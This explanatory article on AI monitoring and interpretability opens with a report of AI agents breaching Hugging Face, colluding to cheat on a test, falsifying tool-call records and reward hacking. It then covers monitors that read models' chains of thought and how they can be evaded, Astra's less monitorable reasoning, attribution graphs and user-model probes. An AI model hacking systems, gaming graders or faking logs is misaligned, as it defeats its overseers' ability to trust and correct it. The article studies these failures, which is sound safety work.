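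The agents' written reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked. They wrote that this scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained in the wrong way, though OpenAI was not running that check. Someone who saw only the break-in might conclude that the agents wanted to steal the test's answers, but within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out a general way to produce those answers. METR also found that the agents recognized the attack as outside their task but joined it anyway, to help the group's research into cheating.

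The motive is more credible because the agents' messages and actions fit it too. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board, as one would expect if the agents were looking for ways to pass tasks they could not solve.

OpenAI also reviewed the reasoning, actions and outputs from millions of past runs. It found that cheating had become more common over the training runs that produced the main model behind the attack. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorized communication between agents stayed fairly constant, but the more serious kind rose sharply. Training had sometimes rewarded such conduct. For example, an agent that had to recreate a hidden program found a way to copy it instead and earned the reward.

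OpenAI might have had an earlier warning if it had measured these trends during training. But it acknowledges that hindsight helped its searches find the relevant behaviour. A search of written reasoning can also miss an agent that cheated without writing about it.

METR found clear signs in at least 96 transcripts (about 7 per cent) that agents had falsified the record of some tool calls. All the cases it found were small trials, but it could not rule out subtler cases. OpenAI states that no attempt it observed affected the logs given to its graders or monitors. This is hard to reconcile with METR's finding unless those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. In the cases METR examined, the agents wrote that they wanted to fool the automated scorer, not people.

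The agents did not seem interested in altering their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why, but suggests that OpenAI's practice of not training on chains of thought may have left the agents unconcerned about anyone reading them. This gives the practice some support, but METR did not test the explanation.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so METR could not read them all by hand either. It delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits. These agents missed data, invented differences between datasets and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. METR noticed no deliberate deception in the analysis but was not confident that it would have caught any. Automated monitors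 may make similar mistakes, and people have much less time to check a monitor's work when it runs live.

METR's private report to OpenAI contained more than 100 excerpts of the raw text, but OpenAI allowed METR to publish only 30 and METR had to paraphrase the rest.

### Extending the monitor to every agent with tools

OpenAI's August 18 post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a broader system. Small classifiers check the model's activations at every token and pass suspicious cases to more expensive automated investigators, which examine the tool calls, the available reasoning and the full sequence of activity. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern. For a likely breach of a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, who should pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that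 the alarm is false.

At that point, OpenAI required the system for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and all evaluations that involved tools. For Astra, a more capable, then unreleased model, it required monitoring whenever the model used tools. Monitoring added roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of running the monitored models, though this varied widely. In the August 26 report, OpenAI set the goal of covering every workload in which a model has tools.

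OpenAI also claimed that the new system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The claim is plausible, since the agents had reached the internet by July 8 and often wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI did not publish results from replaying the incident through the system, or say how many false alarms the system would have raised during the same period.

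The number of false alarms matters because so many agents run at once. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that detecting misconduct in one trajectory is not the same as raising usable alerts across millions of them. His conclusion that chain-of-thought monitoring offers "little practical protection" seems too strong given how explicit the agents' reasoning was, but scale is a real problem. If a monitor wrongly flagged 1 per cent of 30,000 runs as critical, staff would receive 300 false pages and have half an hour to settle each one. OpenAI's use of several monitoring stages should reduce this number, but the company has not said by how much.

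### GPT-6 Astra's less revealing reasoning

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3 and extended the monitoring to all tool use by its customers. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published the same day, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol because its reasoning was less likely to include incriminating information. Astra's system card, a longer safety document, calls this a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. The system card also states that monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths.

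Astra also has more control than GPT-5.6 Sol over what appears in its reasoning. Forkast reports that Astra scored 60.9 per cent on a measure of this control, while Sol scored 16.1 per cent. This weakens the assumption that the model can't keep incriminating thoughts out of the text, though a high score doesn't show that the model uses this control to mislead anyone.

OpenAI's tests show that models can sometimes evade such monitors, though the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to do so. OpenAI found no sign of reasoning hidden in unrelated text. From these results, it infers that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That would fit the argument that hard tasks force a model to write its steps down, but the conclusion is still tentative.

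OpenAI responds to concerns about the decline by saying that monitoring is only one layer of protection. It regards alignment (training that makes a model behave as intended) as the main one, and it also limits what its agents can access. It reports that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol.

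The two findings are hard to separate because, if the system that raised those flags relied on the models' reasoning, less revealing reasoning could explain part of the improvement. On September 9 OpenAI added a caution to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. It advised readers to consider the limits of monitoring and the possibility that the model recognized a test. Such recognition may show up in the model's internal states even when the model writes nothing about it. On September 29 OpenAI added an appendix on "dots", agents that run on Astra. Because they run continuously, monitors have more activity to cover.

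Astra's architecture may make written reasoning less necessary. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI used looped transformers, which pass information through some of the same layers more than once before emitting a token. Such a model can carry out more successive steps without writing anything, so a task that once required written notes may no longer require them. Nobody has shown that this caused the drop in Astra's monitorability. The experts who spoke to Fortune worried mainly about the precedent, fearing that other companies would extend the technique until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for keeping chains of thought monitorable.

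## Attribution graphs and the computation behind one answer

A model's explanation of how it reached an answer can be wrong, even for simple addition. Researchers at Anthropic asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in October 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens, which is the method most people learn at school.

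Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced the computation behind the 95 and found two parallel paths. One path estimated the size of the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something near 92. The other used only the last digits, like an entry in an addition table: a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model then combined the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5. The team found the same components when it traced the 95 in the conversation that contained the schoolbook explanation.

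The wrong explanation isn't evidence of deceit. Lindsey and colleagues point out that the model learns to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learns to add as training adjusts its weights until the answers are right. The output alone could not have revealed the difference, as with the two programs that both print 102.

### From neurons to features

The steps are hard to identify from individual neurons, the units inside each MLP, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, such as French verbs and phone numbers. A probable reason is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

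Researchers therefore train a sparse dictionary, a second network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few features from a very long list. There are two main kinds. A sparse autoencoder reads an activation and tries to rebuild the same activation from a few features. A transcoder reads the input to an MLP and tries to predict the MLP's output. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, chose transcoders because they imitate a step of the computation, whereas an autoencoder describes the model's state at one point. In its simplest form, a transcoder computes:

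a = JumpReLU(W_enc x)

ŷ = W_dec a

Here x is the residual stream vector that the MLP reads, a is the list of feature activations, and ŷ is the predicted output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. If the encoder W_enc gives three features the values 0.1, 3 and −2, and the threshold is 0.5, only the second feature stays active. The prediction is 3 times that feature's column in W_dec. Training reduces the squared difference between ŷ and the real output, while a penalty on active features keeps most features at zero.

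Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer but contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens the chains a researcher has to follow. For an analogy prompt about Copenhagen, ordinary transcoders produced a seven-step path in which every feature meant "Copenhagen", and the cross-layer version merged them into features in the first layer. But this merging may hide steps that the real model carries out.

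The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at a typical token. Researchers label a feature mainly by reading texts in which it is active, and they make mistakes. The team at first thought the feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" meant "ends in 5", because a 5 often came next. They could correct this by plotting the feature's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every case for a feature that seems to mean "harmful request", so its label is less certain. Barez and colleagues also list instability as a failure mode of sparse autoencoders, meaning that training runs with different random seeds can yield different features.

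### Building the graph

The next step is to replace the model's MLPs with the transcoder's predictions. This produces a replacement model made of features that people can try to interpret, but it only roughly copies the original. In tests on an 18-layer research model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on about half of the prompts, though the team had left out the easiest prompts.

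To study one prompt, the researchers correct the copy. At each MLP they add an error term, the difference between the MLP's real output and the copy's prediction of it. They also hold the attention patterns (how much each token position draws on each earlier one) and the scaling factors at the values the original model produced. These corrections guarantee that the copy gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt, so the matching output is not evidence that the two models work in the same way.

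With those quantities fixed, the input to any feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier parts of the model. Each contribution is an edge in the graph:

A(s→t) = a_s × w(s→t)

Here a_s is the activation of the earlier feature s, and w(s→t) measures how strongly s affects the later feature t. If the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.75 on the "sum is 95" feature, the edge between them is 2 × 0.75 = 1.5. If the "near 92" feature contributes 1 and everything else contributes −0.5, the total is 2, and "sum is 95" becomes active if that total exceeds its threshold. The graph also contains the prompt's tokens, the candidate output tokens and the error terms.

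The model needs something like an addition table because a feature that reads two numbers directly can only add up a contribution from each. If such a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because the second pair of sums has the same numbers in the same positions and so gives the feature the same total input. No single feature of this kind can detect "the sum is 5" without false alarms, so the model has to compute an intermediate step.

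Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so software prunes the graph. It rescales the edges so that the inputs to each node add up to 1 and ignores their signs. It then multiplies the edges along every path to the output and adds up the paths. If N is the matrix of rescaled edges, the total influence is:

N + N² + N³ + …

N covers direct effects, N² covers two-step paths, and so on. The default setting keeps the nodes that carry about 80 per cent of the influence on the output. For one prompt about an acronym, this left 55 nodes. A looser setting left 236 nodes and raised the graph's completeness score from 0.70 to 0.87. This score measures how much of the important input comes from known features. Researchers then group related features by hand, so the tidy diagrams in the two papers depend heavily on human judgement.

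### Testing the graph on the original model

Because the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about Claude. The team tested it by changing features in the original model and comparing the results with the graph's predictions. When they reversed the features for "ends in 6", the whole last-digit path weakened, but the "near 92" features hardly changed. The model then answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, as the graph predicted, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, reversing "ends in 9" should have produced 92, but the model answered 91. The graph correctly predicted which path would weaken but didn't reliably predict the new answer.

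The same addition feature works outside arithmetic problems. In a list of academic references, Claude had to complete the year for volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's founding was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. The "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature was active there, and when the team replaced it with the feature for two numbers ending in 9, the prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. The feature's label is much more credible because it holds in such a different context.

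### A rhyme chosen before its line

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examines how Claude completed a rhyming couplet. The first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and Claude continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit." The researchers had set out to show that the model did not plan ahead. They expected it to write word by word and look for a rhyme only at the end.

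Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Claude had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed the "rabbit" features there, Claude wrote a line ending in "habit". When they suppressed both words and added a "green" feature from another poem, it wrote a line that ended in "green" and no longer rhymed. Making that change at any other token did not affect the ending.

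The planned word also influenced the words before it. The "rabbit" features promoted the comparison "like a", which sets up the word "rabbit", and suppressing them changed that part of the line to suit "habit". A display of token probabilities at the line break would have shown none of this, because the next token was only the start of "His".

In a random sample of 25 poems, adding "rabbit" or "green" features made the line end in the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. This is good evidence that such features can control an ending, but weaker evidence that the model usually plans, because the team found planned words in only about half of the poems it examined. In the others, the dictionary may have lacked the right features, or the model may have chosen the ending without planning it.

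### From a reading to a mechanism

An experiment with a deliberately flawed model shows why a feature's activity doesn't explain a model's answer. Researchers had trained the model to exploit supposed biases in the automated graders used in training, such as giving recipes higher scores for including chocolate, even when it was unsuitable. Lindsey and colleagues found a feature for these biases that was active in all 100 short chats they tried, whatever the subject. A live display would have shown the feature as active in every chat, including those where the biases didn't affect the answer.

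When someone asked for the best ingredient to put in a soup, the model answered "Chocolate". Suppressing the bias features changed the answer to "vegetables", so they influenced it. But the graph showed that ordinary recipe features contributed more to "chocolate", along paths that did not involve the bias features. Training had apparently given the model a habit of recommending chocolate as well as a more general tendency to please the grader. From the suppression result alone, researchers could easily have concluded that the bias features were the main cause.

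Graphs can also show where written reasoning comes from. The hint experiments on chains of thought showed that a hint had changed an answer, but not how. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude a problem that required finding the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate unaided, and then multiplying it by 5. They told it that the user had got a final answer of 4. The graph showed Claude working backwards from this hint, dividing 4 by 5 and presenting the result, 0.8, as the cosine. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the reasoning changed to match. When the problem instead required the square root of 0.64, which Claude can calculate, it did so and reached the right answer whatever the hint.

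The researchers already suspected what they would find in the cosine problem, which made the graph much easier to read. They could not explain why the model used the hint, because that depended on attention.

### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter. Even for these examples, they say their findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

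Attention is probably the largest gap in attribution graphs. The graph includes the information that attention carried from one token to another, but not why attention selected it. In one test, Claude had to choose the year the Second World War ended from three options, and it correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced the answer to a feature for text that follows the letter B, but did not show how the model recognized 1945 as correct. Further experiments pointed to "correct answer" features that probably steer attention towards the right option, but the team had to find these by hand.

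The error terms are another gap. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku failed to reconstruct about 22 per cent of the MLP output, by the team's normalized measure. This missing part matters most on unusual inputs. When a user asked for password-stealing software in scrambled spelling, Claude refused, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The researchers therefore could not trace the origin of the refusal, and someone might be able to hide a request from this method by writing it in an unusual way.

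The graph also omits inactive features, even though a feature can affect the answer by being inactive. Claude has features that make it decline questions it can't answer, and recognizing a famous name suppresses them. If a half-familiar name suppresses them by mistake, the model invents an answer. A graph of that answer leaves out the suppressed features unless a researcher thinks to add them.

Finally, the copy may use different steps from the original. Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence between pairs of features in the graph with the effect of switching off the earlier feature in the original model. The rankings agreed fairly well, with a correlation of 0.72. But when they disturbed the copy and the original in the same way, the results were similar one layer later and diverged over further layers. Long chains in a graph are therefore less reliable than short ones.

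For safety work, these gaps matter more when a graph shows no problem than when it shows one. The cosine example is convincing because the team found the mechanism and tested it. But a graph that shows no sign of deception may be missing the relevant features, and Lindsey and colleagues warn that such a result should reduce suspicion only slightly.

### From research papers to shared tools

The method has become much easier to use since the two papers appeared. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced *circuit-tracer*, a public library for open-weight models, with an interactive viewer on the website Neuronpedia. The library computes attribution graphs and lets users change feature values and see how the output changes. Neuronpedia reports that researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organizations have since replicated and extended the work.

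Work in 2026 has made the method available for more models. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training cross-layer transcoders, which is the most resource-intensive part of the preparation. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4b-it, a Google model that takes images as well as text, although human experts still had to derive the final circuit from the graph. *DifFRACT* (2026) extended it to image generators that start from noise and remove it in steps. Each of its graphs explains one feature at one position and one step, not a whole image.

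These advances make graphs easier to produce, but a graph still covers a very small part of a model's work. Graph size also remains a problem. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) limited its graphs to the 7,500 most influential features, partly because larger graphs were hard to fit in memory.

### Why this is not yet a live tool

Lindsey and colleagues report that a trained researcher can often spot the main mechanism within ten minutes and understand the overall picture in one or two hours, but the tests take more time. Anthropic estimated a few hours of effort for prompts of only tens of words. Each graph explains one output token. At one hour per graph, explaining every token of a 500-token reply would take 500 hours, or more than twelve working weeks, and the user would have acted on the reply long before the analysis was finished.

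Even if the interpretation were automated, building a graph would still take computation that grows with the number of active features. At 235 features per token, a 20-token prompt has about 4,700 active features and a 1,000-token conversation has about 235,000. To build the complete graph, the software has to trace backwards through the model from each active feature. It can save work by starting at the output and following only the strongest influences, but it may then miss a weak early cause. The provider also needs a dictionary for each model. Ameisen and colleagues estimated that training one on a single H100, a high-end AI chip, would take about 210 hours for a model with 2 billion parameters and about 3,844 hours for one with 9 billion.

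Reading features without tracing the edges between them takes far less computation, since an existing dictionary can score each activation as the model computes it. Classifiers built on sparse features use this approach, and the Jacobian lens is another quick way to read active concepts. Neither shows how one step led to the next.

### Meta's LM Transparency Tool

Meta's *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) makes a different compromise between speed and detail. On a web page, the user enters a sentence, selects one predicted token and sees the routes by which information reached it. The tool starts at the prediction and works back through the layers, keeping only the attention links and MLPs that contributed more than a chosen threshold. A single run of the model prepares the routes for every token in the sentence, and the user can switch between them with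 a click.

Clicking on a link shows which attention head was most responsible for it, and clicking on an MLP shows the neurons that contributed most. The tool suggests what an intermediate state means by using the "logit lens", which converts the residual stream at that layer into token scores as if it were the final layer. In one example, a small model had to complete the end year of a war that began in 1732. The tool showed an MLP in layer 10 raising the scores of numbers above 32, which kept the war's end after its start.

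Tufanov and colleagues report that their method is about 100 times faster than typical patching, which replaces one component's activation at a time and reruns the model to measure each effect. They tested the tool on models of up to 30 billion parameters. It needs no trained dictionary, so users can start immediately with a supported open-weight model.

In exchange, the user has to interpret heads and neurons, which have mixed meanings. The importance scores are estimates from a single run, and they don't show what would happen if someone switched a component off. The tool might let a developer check within minutes whether a wrong answer drew on the right part of a document. Like an attribution graph, though, it explains one token at a time, so a user who wanted to understand a whole paragraph would have to click through it token by token.

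## TalkTuner and what a chatbot infers about its user

In *The System Model and the User Model*, the Harvard computer scientists Viégas and Wattenberg (2023) argued that chatbots need instruments people can read at a glance, as a driver reads a fuel gauge. An attribution graph, by contrast, takes a specialist hours to understand. They proposed a panel beside the chat with two sets of live readings. One would show the "user model", which is what the chatbot's internal state represents about the person typing, such as their age or country. The other would show the "system model", which is what that state represents about the chatbot itself, such as whether it is producing fact or fiction.

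The idea grew out of a conversation in Portuguese, a language in which speakers usually have to choose a gender for the person they address. Viégas, a native speaker, asked ChatGPT what to wear to a formal work event, and it addressed her as a man and recommended a suit, as Weaver (2025) recounts in *Inside the Black Box*. When she suggested a dress, it agreed and switched to feminine forms. In English, she could have received the same advice without any sign that it was meant for a man.

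The switch doesn't prove that ChatGPT had a user model because, as Viégas and Wattenberg conceded, even a program that only tracked which words tend to follow others would use feminine forms after "dress". They guessed that a neural network makes the switch through an internal representation of gender that researchers could find and display, but called their argument "tentative and untested".

They also expected the readings to be unstable and saw this as a reason to show them. Other cars sometimes flicker between lanes on a Tesla's screen, which reminds the driver that the software's picture of the road is imperfect. Similarly, a reading that jumps between "child" and "adult" would prompt a user to state their age.

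### How TalkTuner takes a reading

A team led by Viégas and Wattenberg built TalkTuner, the first tested prototype, in 2024. It shows only the chatbot's model of its user. A display of a model's own traits came later, at MIT. TalkTuner runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a 13-billion-parameter chat model from Meta whose open weights gave the team access to its activations.

To train the probes, the team needed conversations with users whose age, gender, education and socioeconomic status it knew. It had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write them while playing users with particular traits, such as an older adult. The team used four categories for age, two for gender, and three each for education and socioeconomic status. It first included a non-binary category but dropped it, partly because the generated conversations and the resulting probes confused gender identity with sexual orientation. The dashboard can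 therefore show a user's gender only as male or female.

To take a reading, the software adds an unfinished sentence to the conversation as if the chatbot were writing it: "I think the {attribute} of this user is". The next word would be the answer, so the residual stream at the end of this sentence should contain information about it. A logistic probe, the weighted sum and sigmoid from the first section, then estimates whether the user belongs to a particular category. The team trained a separate probe for each of the 12 categories at each layer.

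The dashboard updates its confidence scores after every turn. According to Weaver, mentioning a transistor radio might be enough to move the age reading to "older adult".

The appended sentence makes the information easier to read, but the model may compute the user's age only to complete that sentence, and not when it answers a question about pasta. Accurate readings are therefore not evidence that the same information affected the ordinary reply.

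### Steering the reply

The dashboard also lets the user change a reading and regenerate the reply. Behind the button is a form of steering:

h′ = h + N·w

Here h is the residual stream vector at a given layer, w is the weight vector of the probe for the chosen category, and N is the strength of the change. The software makes this change at layers 20 to 29 and does not alter the text of the conversation.

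*Demo of our TalkTuner system*, the project's web page, explains that the probes that read an attribute best were not the best at steering the model. The team therefore trained a second set, called control probes, and used their weight vectors as w. It trained them at the last token of the user's message, without the appended sentence. At that token, the model is about to respond to the user's request, so a direction found there is more likely to affect the response than one found after the unfinished sentence, which may matter mostly for finishing that sentence.

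The team tested the reading probes and the control probes with 30 questions per attribute. It used each set to steer the model towards different kinds of user and had GPT-4 judge whether the replies fitted. The control probes worked better, and their effect grew with the strength of the change, N. As the team increased N for "upper class", LLaMa2Chat recommended increasingly expensive New York apartments and cars, a steady trend that random variation between replies would not produce.

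This is evidence of influence, but GPT-4 probably has many of the same stereotypes as LLaMa2Chat about what rich or poor people want. Its verdicts therefore show that the replies moved towards those stereotypes, not that they would suit real people in each group.

The steering results also don't show what the "upper class" vector represents. It might change the model's estimate of the user's status or simply promote luxury goods, and either would raise the price of the recommended apartments. One test would be to have the user ask for an apartment for a friend on a low income. If the suggestions still became more expensive, the vector would probably be acting on luxury in general.

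The consequences can be serious in either case. In one example, a user asked about travel to Hawaii, and the chatbot's answer no longer included direct flights when the control was set to low socioeconomic status. A cheaper connecting flight may be a sensible suggestion for someone with little money, but the user would not know about the omission and might conclude that there were no direct flights.

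### The accuracy of the probes

On the synthetic conversations, the reading probes were right at least 94 per cent of the time. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, checked how much of that accuracy requires a language model at all. He trained simple classifiers on the words, word pairs and short strings of letters in the same conversations, with no access to LLaMa2Chat's activations. These are the results for held-out conversations:

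| Attribute | Random guessing | Word patterns only | Reading probes | Control probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 25% | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% | 95% |

To interpret such scores, Garg calculates how much of the remaining room for improvement a probe captures:

share = (probe accuracy − word-pattern accuracy) / (1 − word-pattern accuracy)

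For gender, the rounded figures give (0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92), or about a quarter. For education, the share is negative because the word patterns scored slightly higher than the probe. The scores of all four reading probes are within the margin of error of the word-pattern scores.

The likely reason is that a model told to play a child or a wealthy person fills the conversation with clues. Garg concludes that the accuracies neither establish nor rule out an internal user model. His check gave a different result for probes that distinguish true statements from false ones. A word-pattern classifier trained on comparisons of numbers scored only 49 per cent on Spanish–English translations, while the published probes scored 97 per cent.

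A similar transfer test would be more informative for TalkTuner. When Garg trained the word-pattern classifiers on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested them on LLaMa2Chat's, their accuracy fell to 88 per cent for age, 76 per cent for gender and 90 per cent for socioeconomic status. If TalkTuner's probes stayed well above those figures on the same test, they would be detecting something these simple classifiers miss.

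Garg did not test the steering results, so they are the better evidence that LLaMa2Chat's activations contain information about the user that affects its replies.

### The study with 19 people

The team also tested the probes on human conversations by having 19 people use TalkTuner. The readings became more accurate as each conversation went on, and after six turns they matched participants' age, gender and education 78 per cent of the time on average. Over all turns, they were right 70.4 per cent of the time for men and 58.6 per cent for women. With so few participants, the gap could be due to chance, but it would also appear if the model tended to treat users as men until they gave some sign otherwise, as ChatGPT did with Viégas.

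The 78 per cent is less impressive than it looks because the participants were highly educated. If all of them had been college-educated adults, a display that always showed "adult" and "college" and chose the gender by coin toss would have been right 83 per cent of the time. A fairer test would need children, older people and people who left school early.

Eight participants said they were surprised that a user model existed and that it was so accurate. Seven said the dashboard made the chatbot more transparent, and eleven enjoyed it and wanted to use it again. Some used the dashboard to investigate the chatbot's stereotypes and found, for example, that the chatbot gave women less detailed answers than men.

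Participants tended to trust the chatbot more when the dashboard's readings about them were correct. This is a questionable basis for trust, since a chatbot can correctly identify someone as a 30-year-old woman and still give her bad medical advice. Discovering stereotypes often reduced their trust, which seems more reasonable. If users trust a chatbot less after the dashboard reveals that its answers get worse when the user is a woman, that is a sign the dashboard is working.

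The controls made some people uncomfortable. One participant pointed out that a poor user might dislike having to mark their own socioeconomic status as low. Viégas and Wattenberg had anticipated this kind of problem in their essay. A coding assistant might correctly estimate that a programmer is a beginner, and some programmers would find that insulting. Viégas and Wattenberg suggest asking whether each reading is true, necessary and kind, which is an old test for speech.

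Other participants objected to the inference itself. One found it uncomfortable to think that an AI was "analyzing who I am behind the screen", but another preferred seeing the user model to having it work invisibly.

### Wrong about the person, right about the model

A reading can be accurate in the sense that it matches the user, or in the sense that it matches whatever affected the model's reply. The 78 per cent figure measures only the match with the user, but a transparency display needs to show what affected the reply. If TalkTuner had been attached to the chatbot that recommended a suit to Viégas, the most useful reading would have been "male", because it would have explained the advice even though it was wrong about her.

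A user who sees a mistake of this kind can correct it. It would be worse if the dashboard correctly showed "female" but the reply depended on other information that led the chatbot to treat the user as a man, because she would have no reason to question the advice.

TalkTuner offers only indirect evidence that its readings match the model's behaviour. The dashboard displays scores from the reading probes, but the strongest evidence of influence on the model's replies comes from the control probes, which use different weights and a different token. Both sets were trained to detect the same categories, so their readings probably often agree, but that doesn't show that the displayed score measures what shaped the reply.

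A direct test would collect the turns where the reading was wrong about the user. People shown only the replies would judge which kind of user each was written for. If they chose the displayed category more often than the true one, the display would be tracking the model's behaviour. The test should use replies to neutral questions, because a message that mentions a dress could influence the reading and the reply independently.

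Even a good result would apply only to LLaMa2Chat-13B, a small model from 2023. Newer models reason before they answer and handle much longer conversations, so they may store information about users differently. A provider would have to train and test new probes for each model.

### Later work on user models

The most direct follow-up, *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (2026), replaced the synthetic conversations with two sets of real ones from people who had disclosed their demographics. It used these to train linear probes on Gemma and Llama models. In some of the later layers, the probes did better than both random guessing and always choosing the most common group, except that the Gemma probes could not predict education on one of the two sets.

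The same study suggests that real conversations contain far weaker clues than the synthetic ones. The researchers gave the text of 7,481 conversations to another language model, Kimi, and asked it to identify the user's demographics. Kimi was right about gender 58.6 per cent of the time, compared with 49.8 per cent for always choosing the most common answer. It was right about education 33 per cent of the time, compared with 59.7 per cent for the most common answer. Ordinary chats evidently lack word patterns as obvious as those that identified education almost perfectly in TalkTuner's training data.

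These results support the claim that newer models' activations contain some information about their users, but they don't show that a dashboard would be accurate enough to be useful. A probe can do better than always guessing the most common answer and still be wrong about a large share of people.

In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked beyond demographics to cases such as a chatbot that infers that a user is paranoid and then reinforces unfounded fears. They trained decoders to extract such inferences from a model's activations. They report that their decoder did better than asking the model directly and worked in new contexts. It also predicted how the model would behave when they edited its internal states. This last result matters most for a transparency display because it connects the reading to the model's behaviour. TalkTuner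 needed a second set of probes to make that connection.

Viégas and Wattenberg extended their proposal in the article *Dashboards for AI* (2025), adding a model of the world to its models of the user and the system.

### Who else could use the readings

A chatbot can infer personal details whether or not anyone displays its inferences. *Language Models Model Us*, a post from a research training programme, reports that GPT-3.5 could accurately infer demographic information about authors from their essays. The person doesn't have to be talking to the model. *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics* (2025) adapted TalkTuner's prompts to have models estimate someone's gender, age and socioeconomic status from a username on X.

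These inferences have commercial value. Jonathan Zittrain, a Harvard law professor whom Weaver quotes, imagines a car dealer's chatbot that talks casually with a buyer. By the end of the conversation, the model may have inferred fairly accurately how much the buyer is ready to spend. Zittrain suggests that companies tell users what their models infer about them and let users correct mistakes. *DAIQ* (2025), an audit of how models infer demographics from questions, warns that if a model states such an inference, other software may store it in a profile that users "cannot inspect, correct or opt out of".

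A dashboard would let users inspect and correct what a chatbot infers about them, but it could also make it easier to profile them. Information about a user's income is spread across thousands of numbers inside the model, which an advertiser could not interpret without probes. TalkTuner converts this information into a label and a confidence score after every turn. A provider that stored these results would have a demographic record of each user, including people who never opened the dashboard. The provider could reduce this risk by computing the results only when a user asks for them and deleting them afterwards.

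Changing a reading with the controls affects the next reply, but the clues about the user remain in the conversation. A woman who sets her gender to "male" may get a more detailed answer, but the chatbot will still give shorter answers to other women.

Viégas and Wattenberg presented TalkTuner at a 2025 workshop at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. Participants proposed that users should have access to the traits that models infer about them, and called for studies based on real conversations. Some worried that the probes reflected stereotypes more than insight.

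It is unclear whether any deployed chatbot offers such a display. A company that hosts an open-weight model could build one, since TalkTuner's method needs only activations and labelled conversations. For a closed model, only the provider can read the activations. Viégas and Wattenberg suggested in 2023 that providers could return internal readings through their APIs so that other companies could display them. Those companies would then receive the model's estimates of each user's age, gender and social class.

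## The MIT behaviour display and its trial with 246 users

A group at the MIT Media Lab built the other half of the dashboard that Viégas and Wattenberg proposed, a live display of the chatbot's own tendencies. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2026) describes a chat window with a panel that scores the chatbot on six traits: empathy, toxicity, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), romanticness, roboticness and sophistication. The chatbot runs on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta.

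The team wanted to make gradual changes visible. A chatbot may become more flattering over twenty messages without any single reply looking odd, so a user who sees only the text may not notice.

### Turning a trait into a direction

The display represents each trait as a direction in the model's activations. Runjin Chen and colleagues called such directions "persona vectors" in 2025. According to *Nautilus Compass* (2026), a paper on detecting personality changes without access to a model's internals, Chen's team used the vectors to monitor and steer traits, and to predict how further training would shift them.

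A persona vector is a difference of means:

v = m₊ − m₋

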